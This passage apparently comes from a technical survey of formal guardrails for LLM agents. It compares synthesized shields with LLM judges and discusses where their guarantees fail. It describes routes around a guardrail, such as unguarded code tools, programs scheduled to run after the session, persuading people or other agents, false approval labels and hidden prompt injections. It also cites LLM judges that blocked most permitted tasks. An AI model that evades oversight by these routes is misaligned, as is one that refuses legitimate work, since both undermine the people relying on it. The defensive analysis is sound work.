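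Neither ContrAgent nor Agent-C accounts for an uncooperative environment. Suppose an agent must close every case it opens, but may close a case only after a manager has approved. Both systems would let the agent open a case before asking, because it has broken no rule yet and could still satisfy both rules if the manager approves. But the manager may refuse, so no strategy can guarantee compliance once the case is open. A guardrail based on Enf would therefore make the agent obtain approval first.

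MENTOR's game should catch this, but the travel example raises a doubt. An airline could reject every booking, so no strategy guarantees a confirmed one. Under the strict definition, the agent would have lost before its first call, making every call unsafe. MENTOR clearly does not treat the example that way. Anand and colleagues define a call as safe if a compliant complete session is still possible after it, but this cooperative test would also let the agent open the case. A designer who wants both behaviours needs to state an assumption, such as that the airline eventually accepts a valid booking, and leave the manager free to refuse.

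The three systems also handle unfinished duties differently.

| | MENTOR | Agent-C | ContrAgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test of a proposed call | Position in a game solved beforehand | Search for any compliant continuation | Two formulas per contract, updated after each event |
| Open duties | Suggests a useful call and refuses to end the session, up to a limit | Ends the session in an error state | Sends a reminder, then records a failure |
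| Main figure | Tasks completed correctly in all five runs | Sessions without a violation | Permitted tasks completed, and forbidden tasks blocked |

None of them guarantees liveness. MENTOR comes closest because it turns "eventually" into a condition on ending the session, which a filter can enforce. But an agent can keep making safe, useless calls, so MENTOR stops refusing to let it end the session after a set number of calls. On MANTRA the limit was 25 calls out of a maximum of 40, after which an agent could finish with its duties still open.

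### Formal rules or a language-model judge

Instead of synthesizing a guardrail, one can give the policy to a second LLM and have it judge each call. Xiao and colleagues compared the two approaches on seven customer-service domains of SOPBench (also called AgentOrca), with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agent. The policy permitted some tasks and forbade others.

| Method | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked | Extra time per task |
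|---|---|---|---|
| No policy | 91% | 32% | – |
| Policy in the agent's prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.9 s |
| LLM judge | 24% | 98% | 1.3 s |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.1 s |

The judge was as safe as the formal contracts, but it also blocked most legitimate work. Agents under the judge completed 68% of permitted tasks with one or two constraints, but only 6% of those with ten or more. The completion rate under ContrAgent never fell below 77%. With a weaker agent, putting the policy in the prompt blocked only 45% of forbidden tasks, while ContrAgent still blocked 98%.

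DynaGuard did similarly badly in the Agent-C experiments. On retail tasks with Qwen3-32B, it raised conformance from 38% to 77% but cut utility from 26% to 10%. It was also inconsistent in MENTOR's business-class task, where it blocked the initial request in 12 runs and allowed the same request in 2.

These results are strong evidence against the judges tested but weaker evidence against judges in general. The developers of the formal systems ran all three comparisons, and two of ContrAgent's three developers work at Sponsio Labs, which makes the software ContrAgent grew out of. In the Agent-C experiments, the judge had only 8 billion parameters. AgentAuditor, an LLM judge that can look up earlier cases, outscored ContrAgent on R-Judge, a test of recognizing unsafe behaviour in 571 recorded sessions. ContrAgent scored 91.8% on a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms, compared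 with 74.4% for GPT-4o. The cases ContrAgent missed depended on the meaning of a text, which rules about tool calls do not cover.

Formal rules have a similar gap when an attacker hides instructions in a tool's output. When Xiao and colleagues replayed recorded attacks on GPT-4o from the AgentDojo benchmark, ContrAgent's contracts cut the attacks' success rate from 47.7% to 11.1%. A filter that uses an LLM to remove unneeded tools cut it to 6.8%, and the agent completed the same share of ordinary tasks, 71.8%. Across the 22 models in the replay, 82% of the attacks that ContrAgent missed involved no malicious tool call. Because the sessions were recordings, the replay could not test what an agent would have tried after a block.

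Formal systems have the better record so far on rules about which tools an agent calls, in what order and with what arguments. When a rule depends on what a text means, a model has to interpret the text. MENTOR uses that model only to label small points, such as whether the user gave an urgent reason, and the template determines the consequences. A wrong label can still lead to a wrong decision, but an auditor can find that label more easily than the source of an error in a judge's overall verdict.

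## What the guarantee depends on

If an agent can enforce a safety rule, a synthesized guardrail comes with a proof that no run breaks the rule. The proof concerns formulas, automata and games. Applying it to a real agent takes five premises:

1. The formula expresses the rule that the designer intended.
2. The guardrail reads every atom correctly.
3. The atoms and game positions record enough detail.
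4. The game includes everything the environment can do.
5. Every action that could break the rule passes through the guardrail.

If all five are true, no run violates the intended rule. If any is false, the proof still holds for the model but may not hold for the agent.

### Writing the wrong formula

People who know LTL often write formulas that don't mean what they intend. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues began the study reported in *Little Tricky Logic* (2022) after a talk in which a roboticist explained LTL incorrectly and nobody in the audience noticed. A first round with 90 students produced a list of likely misconceptions. Three later rounds tested for these misconceptions in 57 students, 29 researchers (mostly in formal methods) and 11 students who explained their reasoning aloud. The table shows the share of wrong answers.

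| Task | 57 students | 29 researchers | 11 students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translate English into LTL | 47% | 28% | 47% |
| Translate LTL into English | 23% | 15% | 24% |

Greenman and colleagues sorted the errors into eleven types. When people wrote formulas, their most common error was leaving out an "always". In the level-crossing example, ¬(up ∧ train) without the "always" operator G restricts only round 0, so a guardrail built from it would let agent 1 raise the barrier in front of every later train.

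A subtler error came up when participants had to write that a light is on in exactly one state. Students and researchers both wrote formulas of the type F (red ∧ X G ¬red). Suppose a designer uses the same pattern for "pay the invoice exactly once":

F (pay ∧ X G ¬pay)

The formula F(pay ∧ X G ¬pay) requires only that some payment be the last one, although it can be misread as a rule to pay exactly once. An agent can pay the same invoice five times, stop, and comply. A guardrail built from this formula never blocks a payment, because after any number of payments the agent could still pay once more and then stop. The correct formula, ¬pay U (pay ∧ X G ¬pay), bans every payment after the first, so a guardrail built from it blocks the second.

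The participants had no tool to test what their formulas meant, and all the students took the same course at one university. But Greenman and colleagues point out that a tool doesn't help if the system and the formula contain the same mistake, because there is no counterexample to find. Synthesis makes this more likely, since the allowed behaviour comes from the formula. Members of the group have since extended the catalogue of errors to finite traces. They have also built software that trains people to avoid these errors, which they describe in *A Misconception-Driven Adaptive Tutor for Linear Temporal Logic* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2025).

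### Leaving the translation to a language model

LLMs can write the formulas instead, but their accuracy depends heavily on the task. *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025) reports that its method exactly matched the reference formula in about 95% of cases on benchmarks of short, regular formulas. Bayat, Ozay and colleagues built a harder test in *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation* (2026), using 897 randomly generated formulas, each with several English descriptions. The best of five models, Claude Opus 4.7, translated 67.7% of the descriptions correctly. Accuracy fell as the formulas became more complex, but the length of the English text mattered much less. The same model scored 48.4% in a second test, where the atoms stood for coloured regions on a robot's map instead of being abstract placeholders.

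Random formulas are stranger than most company rules, and newer models may do better. The descriptions came partly from other LLMs, and reviewers had to rewrite 29.3% of the paraphrases, which raised the average score by about ten percentage points. Even so, the errors arise in translation rather than in synthesis. The synthesis software found a controller for 97% of the correctly translated robot tasks it supported, and every controller satisfied its formula.

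Syntax checks catch few of these errors. In *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026), 93.7% of outputs were well-formed, but only 27.8% were equivalent to the intended formula. *LTLGuard* (2026) raised one small model's share of valid formulas from 10% to 92.8%, but only about 40% were correct. Dantas and colleagues cite a similar gap for PDDL, a language for planning problems, where LLMs correctly translated between 24.8% and 34.2% of one benchmark.

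Asking the model again may not help either. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) tested six models on 15 requirements, with five attempts at each. Average success on a single attempt ranged from 100% on the easiest requirements to 17% on the hardest one, where four of the six models failed all five times.

A person can check the result. Bayat and colleagues' software translates each formula back into English by fixed rules for the user to confirm, although they have not yet measured how many errors this catches. For the invoice, the user would read something like "eventually the agent pays, and from the next step on it never pays", which is the same reading that misled people before. Example traces are a better test, because anyone who sees a trace with two payments marked as compliant will notice the mistake. MENTOR's test sessions work on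 this principle. If two translations of a rule differ, a program can also produce a trace that satisfies only one of them, and the designer can decide which verdict is right.

### Misreading the world

A guardrail relies on sensors, tool results or an LLM that labels text to detect events. If one of these reports an approval that nobody gave, the guardrail allows the payment and its log shows a compliant run.

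If the error has a known limit, the designer can include the error in the game. Suppose the water tank's gauge may be off by one unit, so a reading of 2 could mean level 1, 2 or 3. The valve must open at level 1 and stay closed at level 3, so neither opening it nor keeping it closed is safe at all three levels. The environment can always produce this reading, and earlier readings don't help the agent narrow down the level. The specification is therefore unrealizable, although it was realizable with an exact gauge.

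Raising the upper limit from 6 to 7 solves the problem, so one extra unit of capacity is enough here to make up for a one-unit error in the reading. The agent opens a free valve at readings up to 2 and closes it at higher readings. A reading of 2 or less means the level is at most 3, so two open rounds raise it to at most 7. A reading of 3 or more means the level is at least 2, so one closed round cannot empty the tank.

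The positions of this game are belief states, and a move is safe only if it is safe in every situation that the belief state contains. The number of belief states can grow exponentially. The tank's twelve safe positions have 4,095 non-empty subsets, though a solver needs only those that can occur. Orna Kupferman and Moshe Vardi showed in the 1990s that, for a single agent, partial observation does not change the worst-case complexity class of LTL synthesis.

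An LLM that labels text has no such limit on its errors. Any label may be wrong, so a belief state that allows for every possible error can't rule anything out. High average accuracy isn't enough either, because a labeller that is right 99% of the time, with independent errors, gets 100 labels in a row right only 37% of the time. MENTOR's tests showed how much damage a poor labeller can do.

Designers can reduce the risk by taking critical atoms from structured data. "Approved" could depend on an entry in the approvals database, which only managers can change, instead of on someone's claim in an email that a manager agreed. Where text is unavoidable, designers can let the labeller return "unknown" and have the guardrail treat this as "not approved". The remaining errors are then more likely to delay a legitimate payment than to release a forbidden one.

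### Numbers, text and coarse models

A model can leave out detail without losing the guarantee if it includes every change the real system can make. Suppose a model of the tank records only "low", "middle" and "high". If it allows for every possible move between these ranges, the guardrail may block some safe actions but will not permit a dangerous one. Bayat and colleagues build their models of physical systems to satisfy a condition of this kind, but the grid used to shield the simulated lunar lander did not.

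Some rules need detail that ordinary atoms cannot express, such as "never refund more than the customer paid". With one atom for each possible amount, the specification would soon become unmanageable, and for unlimited numbers it would be infinite. Rodríguez, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Shield Synthesis for LTL Modulo Theories*, therefore replace atoms with statements from a mathematical theory, such as comparisons between whole numbers. In their example, the environment chooses a number x in each round and the agent answers with a number y. Two rules always apply:

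- If x is below 10, then y must be above 9 in the next round.
- If x is at least 10, then y must be no greater than x in the same round.

The table shows a run with a shield.

| Round | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 15 | 15 | 7 | 5 | 10 |
| y proposed by the agent | 6 | 5 | 13 | 16 | 11 |
| y after the shield | 6 | 5 | 13 | 16 | 10 |

In round 4, y must be above 9 because x was 5 in round 3, and at most 10 because x is now 10. Only 10 satisfies both limits, so the shield replaces the 11 with 10.

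To construct the shield, the algorithm replaces the comparisons "x < 10", "y > 9" and "y ≤ x" with ordinary atoms. It then works out which combinations the agent can make true for each x. The infinitely many values of x fall into three classes: 8 or less, exactly 9, and 10 or more. The number 9 has its own class because for any smaller x the agent can choose a whole number y that is greater than x and at most 9, but for x = 9 no such y exists. The result is an ordinary LTL game. During the run, a solver converts the atoms of the chosen move back into a number.

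Rodríguez and colleagues describe two versions of the shield. The simpler one follows a single synthesized strategy and corrects any y that makes different comparisons true than the strategy's own y does. If that strategy always outputs 10, the shield replaces the harmless 6 in round 0, because 6 is not above 9. The second version uses the winning region and accepts the 6. For the simpler version, they prove that the shielded system always satisfies the specification, provided that an algorithm can decide the theory's statements of the form "there are values such that for all other values …". The theory of whole numbers with addition and comparison meets this condition.

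This example compares values from a single round. A limit on the total refunded over a session needs a running total, which a tool could supply as another input. But if the model lets the environment set this total freely, the shield must handle jumps in it that could never happen. Arithmetic also doesn't help with rules about the meaning of a text.

### Chance and the limits of the model

The shields described above treat every outcome in the model as possible, however unlikely. A probabilistic shield also accounts for how likely each outcome is. In the version Nils Jansen, Bettina Könighofer and colleagues described in 2020, an algorithm computes the probability of a violation after each move, assuming the agent then acts as safely as possible. The shield blocks moves that are much riskier than the safest one available.

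For example, suppose each open round adds no water to the tank with probability 0.5, one unit with probability 0.4 and two units with probability 0.1. Opening the valve at level 3 causes an overflow only if both rounds add two units, which has probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. A worst-case shield blocks the move, while a probabilistic shield that tolerates a 2% risk allows it.

A small risk on each move can add up to a large risk over a run. If opening the valve at level 3 carries a 1% risk of overflow each time and the inflows are independent, an agent that opens it a hundred times has a 63% probability of causing at least one overflow. To limit the risk for a whole run, a designer must therefore compute it over the whole run. Even then, a 1% bound means that about one run in a hundred may fail, if the probabilities are right. The bound doesn't guarantee that any particular run is safe, and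 it doesn't limit how bad a failure can be.

Probabilities are also unreliable when someone chooses the outcome. If a saboteur controls the inflow, opening the valve at level 3 causes an overflow every time. Similarly, an attacker who hides instructions in a web page will choose wording that an LLM agent handles badly, so the agent's error rate on ordinary pages doesn't reliably predict how often an attack will succeed. A worst-case shield is the better choice here because designing one requires knowing only which outcomes are possible.

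A worst-case guarantee may not exist. On a public road, another driver can always swerve into a car, so no strategy can enforce "never collide", and the most a designer can guarantee is a limit on the probability of a collision. Neither kind of shield covers an outcome missing from its model, such as a burst pipe that adds ten units to the tank at once. An adaptive shield can repair its specification only after the tank has overflowed.

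### Actions that bypass the guardrail

The fifth premise is that every access to a protected resource goes through the check, which security engineers call complete mediation. LLM agents can easily break this requirement because many of their tools are general. If a guardrail controls a "delete" tool but the agent can also run programs, a program appears in the log only as the atom "run_code", whether it adds two numbers or deletes the customer database. An agent might also schedule a program to run after the session, or persuade a person or another agent to do what its own guardrail forbids.

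The designer can close many of these routes by putting the guardrail next to the resource instead of next to the agent. If only the guardrail holds the password to the payment service, a program that the agent writes cannot make a payment without going through the guardrail. General tools can run in an isolated environment without access to protected files or networks. The guarantee then also depends on the isolation software, which is easier to test than a list of everything a program might do. If isolation isn't possible, the designer can model "run_code" as able to do anything that the agent's permissions allow, and the guardrail will block it wherever that could break a rule.

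### Guardrails learned from consequences

Some researchers do without a formula and train a guardrail on what happens after each action. Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025), in *From Refusal to Recovery*, need only a simulator and a margin, a number that measures how far a situation is from failure. For a shopping agent, the margin is the budget minus the total in the cart. The value of a situation is

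V = the maximum, over all policies, of the smallest margin during the run.

If V is negative, the agent cannot avoid failure. The situations where V is at least zero therefore correspond to the winning region of a safety game. Pandya and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a small language model, ReGuard, to estimate V from text descriptions. If an action's estimated value is zero or less, ReGuard replaces it with an action of its own.

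In the first of three simulated settings, an LLM steered a car past obstacles. The table shows how several guardrails performed when they controlled the car themselves.

| Guardrail | Reached the goal safely | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Same method, but with exact positions instead of text | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| Model trained on an LLM judge's scores | 44.4% | 55.6% |
| GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, untrained | 39.5% | 59.4% |

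In the second setting, an agent had to get a shopping cart below $50 before checkout and had time to remove only five items. One cart held seven items worth $469.89. An untrained Llama model with 8 billion parameters kept a $101.99 item and ended at $118.98, while Pandya and colleagues report that ReGuard got the cart down to $40.94. ReGuard and GPT-4o each succeeded with seven of eight starting carts, and an untrained model of ReGuard's size succeeded with five.

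In the third setting, the guardrail could only advise a simulated human driver. When it gave advice only at dangerous moments, the share of safe arrivals rose from 44.9% to 64.2%. The share rose from 26.4% to 41.6% with a driver who followed only advice that sounded urgent. Giving advice was easier than it would be in practice because the model's prompt already contained the correct steering direction.

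These results are good for a small model that reads only text, but they come without a proof. ReGuard recognized only 56% of the actions from which its own fallback failed to recover. It also defines value as an average over what may happen next. Suppose an action leads to a situation with value 10 nine times out of ten and to one with value −5 otherwise. The average is 8.5, so the action can count as safe even though it leads to failure one time in ten.

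Learning also doesn't remove the need for the other premises. The margin has to reflect what the designer wants, and if it is based only on the budget, an empty cart scores best. The simulator has to resemble the real world, and Pandya and colleagues acknowledge that reliable simulators do not yet exist for many kinds of agent. Actions can also still bypass the guardrail.

Where a formula for safety is available, it can do better than a learned guardrail. For example, a cart is safe exactly when removing its most expensive items, as many as time allows, would bring the total to $50 or less. A guardrail that checks this condition needs no training and is right for every cart. Learned guardrails are more useful where nobody can state such a condition.

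### What remains when a premise fails

Some failures leave part of the guarantee intact.

| Failure | What remains |
|---|---|
| One formula in a set is too weak. | The guardrail still enforces the other formulas. |
| A label is wrong without any limit on the error. | Rules that do not depend on the label still hold. |
| The model is coarse but includes every real outcome. | The full guarantee remains, but the guardrail may block safe actions. |
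| An event occurs that the model excludes. | The guarantee holds up to that event, and can resume if the new position is still winning. |
| The probabilities are wrong, but the possible outcomes are right. | A worst-case guarantee is unaffected; a probability bound no longer holds. |
| The agent can bypass the guardrail. | Only the calls that pass through it are sure to follow the rules. |

The guarantee does not hold for a rule if the formula meant to express it is too weak, or if the rule depends on an unreliable label. It also does not hold for any outcome that the agent can bring about by another route. For example, if the agent can pay through an unguarded program, a guardrail on the payment tool does not guarantee that the company pays each invoice only once.

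These failures are also the hardest to notice. An event outside the model, such as a ten-unit jump in the water level, can show up in the guardrail's own record. But a weak formula, a false approval or a payment made by another route leaves a record with no violation. To find these failures, someone has to compare the record with an independent source, such as the company's bank statement.
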